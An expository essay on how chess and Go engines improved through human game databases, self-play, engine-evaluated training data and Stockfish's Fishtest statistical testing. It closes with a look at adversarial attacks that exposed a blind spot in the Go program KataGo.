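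Such statistics are only reliable near the start of a game. Ignoring draws, it takes about 2,400 games to measure a move's expected score to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Popular openings have been played often enough. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve that each occur more than 100,000 times in one online database. But most positions from the middle of a game have occurred only once, and one result is weak evidence of how good a move is.

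Developers can also use a database of games to set the weights in an evaluation function, as Deep Thought's team did with games between masters. The program picks a move in a position from one of the games. If its move differs from the master's, the developers adjust the weights so that the master's move scores better. They repeat this over many positions.

The method went furthest in shogi, or Japanese chess. According to Silver and colleagues, Tomoyuki Kaneko and Kunihito Hoki used expert games to set the weights of a million features, far too many to set by hand. Their related work became part of Bonanza, the engine that won the 2013 World Computer Shogi Championship. Bonanza also shows that a program can learn from people's moves and still become stronger than they are. If it judges positions about as well as an expert and looks much further ahead, it can play better than the expert.

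### What moves and results can teach

A network that predicted masters' moves perfectly would repeat their mistakes. It might still play a little better than a typical master, because different players make different mistakes and the most popular move is often sounder than one player's choice. However, it could not learn good moves that masters never play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argue more generally in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that human data may limit what a program can learn from it.

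Learning from the results of human games has a different limit from learning from the moves, because a program can learn from results something that most of the players did not know. Suppose few masters dare to try a certain sacrifice, but those who do usually win. A program that learned only from moves would avoid the sacrifice, while one that learned from results could discover that it was good.

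Results are much noisier than moves, though. A player can win from a bad position because the opponent blunders 30 moves later. Human results also depend on how hard a position is for people to play. If the only good defence is very hard to find, the attacker will score well in human games, and a program trained on those games would overrate the attack against another engine.

DeepChess, a program from 2016, learned to compare pairs of positions from expert games. Its developers left drawn games and captures out of the training data. Silver and colleagues put its strength at a strong grandmaster level, hundreds of rating points below the best engines of the time. Training on the results of human games could therefore still produce a very good player in 2016, but not a competitive engine. Part of the gap may have come from speed, since a neural network of that kind was much slower than a hand-written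 evaluation.

### Learning by self-play

Some chess programs learned from their own games long before such programs could compete with the best engines. In 2000, Don Beal and Martin Smith published a program that started with random piece values and improved them through self-play. Meep, from 2009, also started with random weights, and after training it beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. These programs were not limited by human games, but they were far weaker than hand-tuned engines.

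DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, combined self-play with a large neural network and much more computing power. Silver and colleagues describe a cycle with five steps:

1. The network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move and a value, which estimates who will win. At first its weights are random, so both are useless.
2. A Monte Carlo tree search examines 1,600 continuations. It favours moves that have led to good values so far, and also moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried.
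3. The program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. These visit counts are usually a better guide than the network's original probabilities.
4. The program plays both sides until the game ends and records who won.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's visit counts and its value moves towards the result. The next games use the improved network.

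In symbols, let p be the network's move probabilities, v its value, π the shares of visits in the search, and z the result, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training tries to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum runs over all the moves. The first part is large when the network misjudges who will win. The second is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search preferred. A further term, not shown here, discourages very large weights.

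In self-play, the network learns from moves chosen by its own search instead of from human moves. The finished network had a rating of 3055 when it played its most likely move without searching, and 5185 when it used the search. It could therefore learn from a player about 2,100 points stronger than itself. As the network improved, the search improved too, so the training moves kept getting better, whereas the quality of the moves in a database of human games is limited by the skill of the people who played them.

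Self-play can also produce too little variety, because a program that always chose its highest-rated move would keep repeating the same few games. Human games vary more because they come from thousands of players with different tastes. To avoid repetition in self-play, AlphaGo Zero chose its first 30 moves partly at random and added random noise to the network's move probabilities.

### A comparison from Go

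AlphaGo Zero's developers also ran the closest thing to a controlled test of the database premise. They trained two networks of the same design, one on human games from the KGS Go server, which they describe as amateur games, and the other on 4.9 million games of self-play over three days.

The network that learned from human games correctly predicted 54.3% of moves in a separate set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. But the self-play network produced the stronger player after less than 24 hours of training, so learning to predict human moves was not the same as learning to win.

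Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at predicting the results of professional games, but their figures show the opposite. Its average squared error was 0.207, compared with 0.177 for the self-play network, which had never seen a human game. Even if the figures are right, this was not a fair test of how much a network can learn from human results. The developers had given results only a hundredth of the usual weight when they trained the first network, because it tended to memorise them.

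The test also favoured self-play in other ways. Amateur games are weaker than professional ones. A recorded game gives only the move played, while the search gives a probability for every move it considered. The self-play network also got a constant supply of new games, which took a lot of computing power to generate. The experiment shows that self-play can beat a large fixed database, but not how much of the difference came from the quality of the human moves.

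Another version, AlphaGo Master, trained first on human games and then by self-play. It beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human games did not limit it to human strength. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 rating points. Master also used hand-made features and a different way of evaluating positions, so the human games may not have caused its defeat. But the match shows that a program could reach that level without human games.

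People still contributed a great deal by designing the network. The developers trained four designs on the same stored self-play games. Changing the type of network added more than 600 points, and making one network predict both moves and results added around 600 more. These gains came from knowledge of machine learning and required no new games or advice from Go players.

### AlphaZero and Stockfish

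DeepMind then adapted the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. The program had to allow for draws in chess, and it examined 800 continuations in each search during training. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. According to Silver and colleagues, it became stronger than Stockfish after four hours of training, as measured in games with one second a move.

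Training took only nine hours because DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 of its own specialised processors, called TPUs, and used others to train the network. One TPU would have needed about five years to generate the same games. Self-play removed the need for human games but required a huge amount of computing power.

In the first match, published in December 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8 with one minute a move. It won 28 and drew 72, for a score of 64–36 and a lead of about 100 rating points. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, reported that AlphaZero won after four hours of self-training, but the version in the match had completed the full nine hours of training.

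Critics objected to the match conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, considered the result "not particularly meaningful" because of the time limit and Stockfish's settings, according to a comment reproduced in Pineta's Lichess forum post *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Stockfish normally spends extra time on critical moves, but it couldn't do so with a fixed one minute per move.

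People also complained about the size of Stockfish's hash table, where it stores positions it has already searched. ChessBase gave the size as 32 megabytes, which would have been tiny for such a fast machine. The 2017 paper gives 1 gigabyte, so this complaint may have rested partly on a mistake. Other critics questioned the lack of an opening book and the comparison between TPUs and ordinary processors.

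DeepMind answered most of these objections a year later. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with three hours a side plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), and could manage its own time. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

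AlphaZero won almost all the decisive games but scored only 57.5%, which is equivalent to a rating lead of about 52 points, half its lead in the first match. The fairer conditions may have helped Stockfish, but longer games also produce more draws, which reduce the rating difference. The results of the two matches aren't enough to separate these effects.

The team also ran several other matches:

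- AlphaZero beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018.
- It won from the openings used in the 2016 TCEC final, and from each of the most common human openings.
- It beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* notes that Stockfish won a substantial number of these games when AlphaZero had Black. AlphaZero chose some of its opening moves at random to avoid repeating games, which Silver and colleagues say led to more losses.
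- It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. With a thirtieth, Stockfish came out ahead, as chess24 reported.

The match in which AlphaZero had a tenth of its opponent's time also weakens the objection about hardware, because AlphaZero would probably still have won on a machine several times slower. This holds even though its hardware is hard to compare with ordinary machines. DeepMind (2018) compared the speed of one of AlphaZero's four TPUs to that of a Titan V graphics card, but warned that the two designs are not directly comparable. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* described the Titan V as nearly identical in performance to a card that then cost $1,200.

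AlphaZero showed that a top chess program does not need human games. It is weaker evidence for the prediction that self-play takes over because humans can no longer help programs improve. Its 52-point lead over Stockfish was only about a year's progress at the SSDF's long-run rate, and Stockfish kept improving with a hand-written evaluation. By January 2020, the Stockfish team claimed a gain of 150 points over the version that had lost to AlphaZero. The testing conditions were different, but Stockfish had probably caught up with the AlphaZero of 2018.

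In another result from that period, a September 2019 version of Stockfish beat AllieStein, a neural-network engine, in the sixteenth TCEC final, with 14 wins, 5 losses and 81 draws. For about two years, then, hand-written and self-taught evaluations were both competitive, so human knowledge of chess was still useful after self-play began to work.

### Openings that AlphaZero found for itself

AlphaZero also rediscovered much of what people know about openings. Silver and colleagues found that it played each of twelve popular openings frequently at some stage of its training. According to ChessBase (2017), it played the French Defence often early on, played it less after two hours, and ended up favouring the English Opening and the Queen's Gambit.

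A database of human openings is less valuable for teaching a program because self-play can reach many of the same positions. AlphaZero arrived at human openings through self-play, which suggests that centuries of human practice had found many sound moves.

Self-play in Go similarly rediscovered human knowledge, in a different order from human players, and improved on some of it. AlphaGo Zero first learned common sequences that professionals play in the corners, and later came to favor new versions of them. It learned "ladders", a basic capturing sequence that beginners learn early, only much later in training.

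### Training on engine evaluations

Leela Chess Zero, the open-source recreation of AlphaZero, also began with random weights and learned from its own games. It made this kind of training available outside DeepMind. Other engines did not use a large network because it was too slow for a search that examines millions of positions a second.

NNUE solved this problem with a much smaller network. Most of the board stays the same after a move, so the engine can update its earlier calculation instead of repeating it all. According to *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026), the method came from computer shogi in 2018. Stockfish adopted it two years later.

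The Stockfish team trained the first of these networks on millions of positions that the program had evaluated by searching to a moderate depth. Later networks also learned from positions that Leela had evaluated. Komodo's team trained Dragon's network in much the same way. In each case, the network learned to predict evaluations produced by a search, which were better than those the evaluation function could produce without one.

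Stockfish's first network, like Dragon's, therefore picked up some human chess knowledge indirectly. But grandmasters did not have to provide any games or evaluate any of the millions of positions. An engine could evaluate them much faster and, by 2020, much better.

### A new network for Leela

A recent result from Leela shows how much people can still add by designing better networks. Leela used convolutional networks in earlier tournaments. These combine information from small neighbourhoods of squares, but a bishop can affect a square at the other end of the board. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that treats the 64 squares as separate items and learns which squares matter to each other in a given position. For a rook, it can give extra weight to the squares in its row and column.

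Monroe and colleagues compared this network with an older convolutional one of about the same size. Engines using the two networks and the same search played 2,000 games at each of three time limits. The new network was 112, 111 and 105 rating points stronger, each with a margin of error of 7 points. Versions of Leela with networks of this kind also won three TCEC tournaments ahead of Stockfish.

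The gain of over 100 points is large compared with the 46 points between Stockfish 16 and 17, but it does not measure a year's progress, because the comparison was with an older design and Leela had already used networks with the new features in 2024. The games also began from unbalanced openings, which make rating differences larger. In a smaller test without search, Monroe and colleagues compared networks that were trained on the same games and differed only in how they represented the relations between squares. The network using the new method was 83 points stronger than the one using the simplest alternative.

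The developers trained the new network on stored self-play games from an April 2024 run of Leela, using only games played after Leela's strength had levelled off. The new network still became stronger than the one that had played those games, which had the same main features but was only about half the size. So a larger network of the same kind could still play better after self-play had stopped improving the smaller one. The designers used knowledge of how chess pieces move, which any beginner has.

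### Human positions with an engine's judgement

Some researchers train networks on positions from human games but not on the moves the players chose. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate the possible moves. They trained networks to predict these evaluations without search. Their largest training set contained 15.3 billion evaluations.

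The largest network played at grandmaster level against people without looking ahead. It did not learn from the moves people chose or the results of their games. It could not fully match Stockfish, but training on positions from human games may not be why, because a network that evaluates moves without searching will miss some tactics that a search can find.

Tests by Monroe and colleagues allow a rough comparison with networks that learned from Leela's self-play. All the networks in this table played without search, evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the best move. The margins of error are 36 points.

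| Network | Training positions | Source of the judgements | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, new design | Self-play | Leela's searches and results | 2466 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, largest | Human games | Stockfish 16 | 2299 |
| Leela, convolutional | Self-play | Leela's searches and results | 2168 |

The older of the two Leela networks, which were trained on positions from self-play, was 131 points weaker than the network trained on human positions. This suggests that self-play positions aren't much better for training. The table can't show that human positions are better either, because the networks also differed in design and in how they were trained. But it does show that a network can learn a great deal from human positions when a strong engine evaluates them.

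*PAWN* uses the same combination to predict the value of a piece in a particular position. Tang and colleagues took positions from grandmaster games, had Stockfish 17 evaluate each one with and without the piece, and trained networks to predict the difference. Their best networks had an average error of 0.65 pawns on games played at slow time limits in 2023, and 0.73 pawns on a collection of Magnus Carlsen's games, which included fast online games with more unusual positions. They trained a separate network on each collection, so they did not test whether unusual positions would make one network better overall.

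### Predicting human moves

Human moves remain useful for training programs to predict what people will play, as the Maia networks do. Monroe and colleagues trained the latest version, Maia-3, on blitz games from Lichess and gave it both players' ratings as input. In a test on other games, it correctly predicted 57.1% of moves, compared with 55.9% for the previous best program.

Maia-3 also takes the seven previous positions into account. In a smaller version of the network, this raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%. Earlier moves can reveal a person's plan or weaknesses, which makes the next move easier to predict. They do not affect which move is best, apart from rules about repeated positions and similar details.

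Maia's accuracy at predicting weaker players' moves seems to level off at around 50%, because these players often choose different moves in similar positions. An engine's evaluations would not help much, since they show which move is best and not which mistake a person will make. A stronger engine therefore cannot replace the human games that Maia learns from. Predicting human moves is useful for teaching and for creating human-like opponents, but a version of Maia that predicted them better would not necessarily play stronger chess.

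### Which part of human games loses value

For a program that is trying to win, the moves are the first part of a human game to lose value as training data. A grandmaster's move is a good example for a program that plays worse than a grandmaster, but a strong engine can search the same position and find a better one. The Go experiment supports this most directly, although its human games came from amateurs. In chess, Ruoss and colleagues left out the human moves and still trained a program that plays at grandmaster level without search.

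The evidence about training on game results is weaker. A program could in principle learn something from the results of human games that the players did not know, and DeepChess became strong without copying moves. But nobody has compared training on human and self-play results while keeping the number of games and everything else the same. Self-play can supply far more results, and fewer of them depend on crude mistakes as the program improves. These advantages probably matter more than any information that only human results contain.

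Positions from human games remain more useful, because an engine can re-evaluate a position even if both players misunderstood it. Human games also contain plans and mistakes that a strong program would avoid, so they include positions that a program learning only from its own games may never reach and may misjudge. Human games are a convenient source of such variety, but developers can also create it with random moves.

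The timing gives little support to the idea that progress slowed because databases of human games stopped being useful. If programs passed the best players in 2006, an engine could already have improved on most grandmaster moves by then. Yet the SSDF list suggests that better software added about 33 rating points a year between 2006 and 2020. The top engines still used hand-written evaluations during that period, and developers could tune them with test games between engines. When developers replaced these evaluations with networks trained on engines' assessments of positions, Stockfish gained about 130 points at once.

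Those tests still use human openings. Monroe and colleagues started the games between the two Leela networks from a collection of 2.6 million unbalanced human openings that the Stockfish project had assembled.

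## Testing and competition between programs

According to the argument, self-play and competition between programs should take over once people can no longer help. Both are now central to how developers improve engines. Stockfish's developers rarely accept a change to the way it plays until they have tested it in tens of thousands of games, and they train its networks with help from its closest rival, Leela. Games show which ideas work, but programmers still have to think of them. Developers also relied on games between programs before 2006, so this method did not begin as a replacement for grandmasters.

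### How Fishtest tests a change

Programmers usually test software against known correct answers, but Chess for All Ages' *Chess Engines* (2015) quotes a video explaining why this doesn't work for chess strategy. A developer can check that an engine's moves are legal, but doesn't know the correct move in most positions. Neither does a grandmaster adviser once the engine is the better player. Developers can still test the engine by having it play games, because they can see who won without knowing the correct moves.

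Stockfish's developers have used Fishtest since 2013, when a programmer named Gary Linscott set it up. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* sets out the procedure:

1. A developer makes one change in a separate copy of the code and submits it.
2. Volunteers' computers compile the old and new versions, play them against each other in batches and send the results to a server.
3. In the first test, each side has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second a move.
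4. If the change passes, it goes through a second test with games six times as long.
5. If it passes again, the developer asks the maintainers to adopt it. They can still refuse, for example because a small gain does not justify a lot of complicated code.

Fishtest can also adjust the program's numerical values automatically. It raises some values slightly and lowers others, runs two games between this version and one with the opposite changes, and moves the values towards the winner's. The steps get smaller over time. Kaufman had to guess a starting weight for each of Rybka's evaluation terms, whereas this method can start from a poor guess. It works badly for values that rarely affect a game, because the results are then mostly luck.

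### When a test stops

Playing a fixed number of games would waste many of them on changes that are obviously bad. Fishtest uses a sequential test, which weighs the evidence as results come in. The test compares two hypotheses: that the change gains nothing, and that it gains some small amount chosen in advance. The server repeatedly calculates the log-likelihood ratio,

LLR = ln(P₁ / P₀),

where P₁ is the probability of the results so far if the change gains the chosen amount, and P₀ is their probability if it gains nothing. Good results raise the ratio and bad ones lower it. The change passes if the ratio reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, and fails if it falls to −2.94. With these bounds, a useless change has about a 5% chance of passing, and a change that gains the full amount has about a 5% chance of failing.

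A useless change therefore has at most about one chance in 400 of passing both tests. If developers submitted 10,000 useless changes, as many as 25 might pass both. The second test is a little stricter than the first. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists its two hypotheses as gains of 0.5 and 2.5 points, compared with 0 and 2 in the first.

### How many games a small gain takes

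Suppose a new version is two rating points stronger than the old one and half their games are draws. Its expected score is about 50.29%. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of 0.354 points, so the average result of N games has a standard error of 0.354/√N. For the extra 0.29% to equal two standard errors, the developer needs

N = (2 × 0.354 / 0.00288)² ≈ 60,000 games.

A grandmaster who played five games every day would need about 33 years to play 60,000 games. For the same precision, testing two versions of a program against a person also takes four times as many games in total as playing them against each other, even if the person is as strong as the program. The developer has to measure each version against the person and subtract one result from the other.

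Fishtest needs fewer games because it counts the two games from each opening as a pair. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250817-2046* (2025) gives the results for a change meant for very long games. In its first test, the new version won 15,908 games, lost 15,609 and drew 29,279, a gain of 1.7 rating points. It won 5,905 pairs, lost 5,604 and tied 18,889. Pair results vary so little that a two-point gain would be two standard errors above zero after about 23,000 games.

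The test still ran for 60,796 games because it was designed to detect an even smaller gain. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, Fishtest sets its hypotheses in "normalized" rating points, which account for how much results vary. Using these points makes the expected length of a test independent of the openings and the share of draws. In the August 2025 test, two normalized points equaled about 0.9 ordinary ones.

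We can reproduce the server's figure with an approximation:

LLR ≈ N d (m − d/2) / s².

Here N is the number of games, m is the average score minus one half, d is what m would be if the change gained the chosen amount, and s² is the variance per game after pairing. With N = 60,796, m = 0.00246, d = 0.00125 and s² = 0.0474, the result is 2.94, the value at which the test stopped. By the same method, a change that makes no difference takes an average of about 160,000 games to test.

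The August change passed its second test after another 24,914 games, for a total of 85,710. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) reports that a change to Stockfish's settings in May 2026 took 122,532 games over two tests. That is over 160 times as many games as Sonas could find between people and leading programs over fifteen years.

### What the testing produces

Volunteers' computers test more than 10,000 proposed improvements a year. In 2023 the Stockfish team said Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores. In the second test, a game of 60 moves takes up to about three minutes, so 60,000 games could take one core over four months. Ten thousand cores could finish them in about 20 minutes.

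The gains are small compared with the number of tests. At 10,000 tests a year, Stockfish gained about one point for every 250 tests between versions 16 and 17. Many of the ideas tested fail, and some tests only check that developers can remove code without weakening the engine.

The release dates show that progress has been uneven. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026) dates version 18 to 31 January 2026, and version 19 followed in September.

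| Versions | Time between releases | Gain in the team's tests | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 17 | 14 months | Up to 46 | Up to 39 |
| 17 to 18 | 17 months | Up to 46 | Up to 33 |
| 18 to 19 | 7 months | Up to 44 | Up to 73 |

The team chooses when to publish a new version, so the similar gains in the table don't mean that progress was steady. The team also reported gains of about 50 or 60 points in its release notes for versions 6, 7 and 11.

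In December 2025, a contributor to the TalkChess discussion *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025) expected Stockfish's progress to stall again after a few more small gains from new network inputs that show which pieces are under threat. The forecast looks wrong so far, since version 18 already had these inputs and version 19 still made a similar gain. The Stockfish team credits part of the improvement to version 19's network, which added information about pairs of pawns and removed redundant information about threats.

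### Whether steady gains need more tests

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied the relation between testing and progress in *Estimating Idea Production*. They measured Stockfish's efficiency from 2013 to 2024 by converting its rating gains into equivalent speed, and compared this with the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day. They used an equation that economists apply to research:

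(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ.

A is the engine's efficiency, I is the number of tests, and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. A positive β means improvements get harder to find as the engine gets better. A positive λ means more testing speeds up progress.

They estimated β at 0.476 (standard error 0.066) and λ at 0.392 (standard error 0.079). If the number of tests doubles, efficiency grows about 31% faster. If efficiency doubles while the number of tests stays the same, growth slows by about 28%.

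They estimate the return to research effort, r = λ/β, at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. To keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate, the number of tests has to grow 1/r times as fast, or about 1.2% for every 1% of efficiency. By their conversion, a constant percentage gain in efficiency each year adds a constant number of rating points. So if the model is right, steady rating gains require more and more tests.

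Efficiency grew 55% a year while the number of tests grew 23%, a ratio of 2.4. That ratio would measure the return to effort only if growth had settled into a steady pace, and the fitted model implies that it had not. If tests keep growing 23% a year, efficiency growth should eventually fall to about 19%, which would reduce the yearly gain from roughly 80 rating points to fewer than 30.

The team's figures since 2023 fall between those two rates. The gains in the table add up to as much as 136 points in a little over three years, or about 43 a year. This fits a gradual slowdown as improvements become harder to find. Programs were already stronger than the best players when the study's data began, so the loss of human help is a less likely cause, and the study cannot show whether progress changed when programs passed those players.

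There are several reasons to be cautious about the estimate of r:

- The number of tests may depend on progress. Volunteers and programmers may do more when the engine is improving quickly, which would make testing look more effective than it is. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this. They found a statistically significant link between tests and progress (p ≈ 0.004), but they call the evidence weak.
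- They relied on Stockfish's results against its own earlier versions. Such results imply a much larger gain in efficiency than Hippke's direct match. Scaling down all their efficiency gains to agree with his result would lower r to about 0.65, so steady progress would need even faster growth in testing.
- Tests are only one of the inputs. The neural network that produced the large jump in 2020 came from computer shogi, and the count of tests leaves out the computing power that went into training it.

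A test of a strong engine also takes more games. The Chess Programming Wiki suggests hypotheses 10 points apart for weaker engines, 5 apart for most of the top 200, and 3 apart for the top 30. Stockfish's tests use 2. The number of games grows with the inverse square of this difference, so a test with hypotheses 2 points apart takes about 25 times as many games as one with a 10-point difference. Developers need the extra games because the remaining improvements are small and draws are common, and they would need them even if grandmasters could still give good advice.

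### Championships and the rivalry with Leela

Engine championships have far too few games to replace this kind of testing, since even a 100-game final has a margin of error of about 50 rating points. Such small samples can be misleading, as two matches posted on TalkChess show. Stockfish 17 scored 50.1% against version 16.1 in a 400-game match, and the person who ran it complained of minimal progress. It scored 54.3% in the other match, which was 200 games of a chess variant. Both results are compatible with a gain of about 20 points, roughly what the team's figures imply.

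Championships are more useful for showing programmers where another engine is better, as when Houdart saw that Houdini had missed a win that Komodo detected. They also give programmers a reason to keep working, because other engines can still provide a serious contest now that grandmasters cannot.

Stockfish has had a better record than Leela in the main events. By September 2024, according to its team, it had finished first nine times in a row in TCEC's main league and 24 times in a row in the main events of the Computer Chess Championship. Leela, using the Chessformer network, then won major tournaments ahead of Stockfish. Monroe and colleagues still describe Stockfish as generally considered the strongest engine, with Leela often a close second. In September 2026, Stockfish's team claimed that the engine consistently took first place in championships. Leela's victories make that an overstatement,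 though Stockfish may well be the more successful engine overall.

The two projects also help each other. Linscott, who set up Fishtest, became a co-author of Stockfish and later helped start Leela. In 2024 Stockfish's team called Leela's public data "essential" for training its networks. The training data for Stockfish 18 included over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and for version 19 the team used a strong Leela network to re-evaluate hundreds of billions. Leela evaluates positions for Stockfish as grandmaster advisers once did for other programs, but it evaluates far more than any person could.

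This supports the claim that other programs can replace human teachers. It is weaker evidence that competition causes the improvement, because Stockfish benefits from Leela's data whether or not the engines play each other. If Leela's developers had kept their data private, Stockfish might have gained much less from an equally intense rivalry.

### What open source added

Stockfish's team has long argued that open software and data lead to rapid progress. Two of its leading developers sued ChessBase in Munich for breaking the terms of Stockfish's open-source licence, and the two sides later reached an agreement. The team has an interest in arguing for openness, but Houdart, who sold a competing engine, also credited open code with much of his engine's strength.

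In 2013, Grace found no visible acceleration to match this claim. Her data ended just as Fishtest began, so they cover the sharing of code but not the later sharing of a huge testing network. Stockfish gained 379 points on the CCRL list between version 3 in 2013 and version 13 in 2021, or about 47 a year. In Grace's comparison on equal hardware, the best engines had gained 37 a year from 2006 to 2013.

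However, much of the difference may come from the neural network. Without the roughly 130 points that Stockfish gained by adopting one, it improved by about 250 points over seven years, or some 36 a year. This probably subtracts too much, because the 130 points come from a match between two versions of Stockfish. Stockfish was also not clearly the best engine in 2013, so some of its progress was catching up. In *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, Laskos thought that only Rybka had improved as fast, from version 1 to version 3, but he was comparing the progress of two engines rather than that of the best engine available each year.

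The newer figures therefore partly support Houdart but do not overturn Grace's finding. Open code and shared testing made Stockfish the leading engine and kept it improving, but the best available engine did not clearly improve faster before 2020. The case for open source is stronger after that, because Stockfish could adopt a method from shogi and train later networks on Leela's public data.

Open code gives programmers more ideas to try, but it is less useful to an engine with a different design, as Komodo's team found when they tried Stockfish's ideas. How well a search technique works depends on the engine's evaluation and its other search techniques, so each team still has to test it by playing games with its own engine.

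### Gains against an earlier version

A new version's lead over the previous one is usually larger than its gain against other engines. From Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13, the gain in the developers' tests was two-thirds larger than the gain on the CCRL rating list. Part of the difference comes from the unbalanced openings in the developers' tests, and part probably comes from the choice of opponent. A change that helps Stockfish exploit a mistake its previous version often makes will do well in the developers' tests, but it may gain nothing against an engine that doesn't make the mistake.

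A change is also more likely to pass a test when it has been lucky, so the average gain measured in successful tests is higher than the average true gain of the accepted changes. This would happen even if the opponents were unrelated.

JJJ asked in *Stockfish no progress in 2month and half , why ?* why many changes had passed testing while Stockfish's measured lead over an older version had risen only from about 27 points to 29. One reply blamed tests against earlier versions for exaggerating the benefit of each change. But the lead was also measured in a match between versions of Stockfish, so this can't be the whole explanation. Luck in the individual tests probably accounts for some of the gap. Simplifications may also contribute, because developers can adopt them without showing a gain. Fishtest decides whether to approve the removal of code by comparing a loss of 1.75 points with a gain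 of 0.25, so a removal that weakens the program by a fraction of a point can sometimes pass.

Games against an earlier version are still a reasonable way to choose between changes. If they magnify real improvements, developers can detect those improvements with fewer games. But they are a poor measure of how fast engines in general are improving, and the yearly gains in the table above probably overstate that rate.

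### Blind spots that self-play misses

A more serious problem is that a program may never play the moves that would expose its weaknesses. The clearest example is KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it was stronger than any human.

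The attackers were not good at Go. They led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it wrongly evaluated as safe, and then surrounded and captured the ring. The same trick worked against other strong Go programs that the attackers had never trained against. Go experts could also learn it and beat such programs without a computer's help. KataGo's high rating did not reflect this weakness because its opponents in rated games had rarely tried the plan.

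KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on specially constructed positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, usually with another version of the same trick.

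These experiments weaken the idea that self-play can fully replace outside opponents. People chose to look for the weakness and designed the training that found it, even though they could not have beaten KataGo in ordinary play. The results don't show that chess engines have a weakness that can be exploited as reliably. Most top chess engines search much more broadly than KataGo, and an attack that depends on capturing a ring of stones has no direct equivalent in chess.

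In *Diversifying AI*, DeepMind tried to make self-play more varied by training a team of AlphaZero players and rewarding them for playing differently from one another. Together, the players solved twice as many difficult chess puzzles as the ordinary AlphaZero. Different players were also better in different openings, and choosing a suitable player for each opening gave a gain of about 50 rating points over AlphaZero. The team did better on the puzzles partly because it had more than one attempt at each. But it also did better than a more uniform team, which suggests that variety itself helped.

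Competition between engines offers similar variety only if the engines differ. Stockfish and Leela still search in different ways, but Stockfish's networks now learn from Leela's evaluations, so they may copy some of Leela's mistakes. A game between the two is less likely to expose a mistake they share. A weakness can also persist for years despite heavy testing. Stockfish misjudged a fortress against Naroditsky in 2014, and almost twelve years later the Stockfish team listed better evaluation of fortresses among the improvements in version 18.
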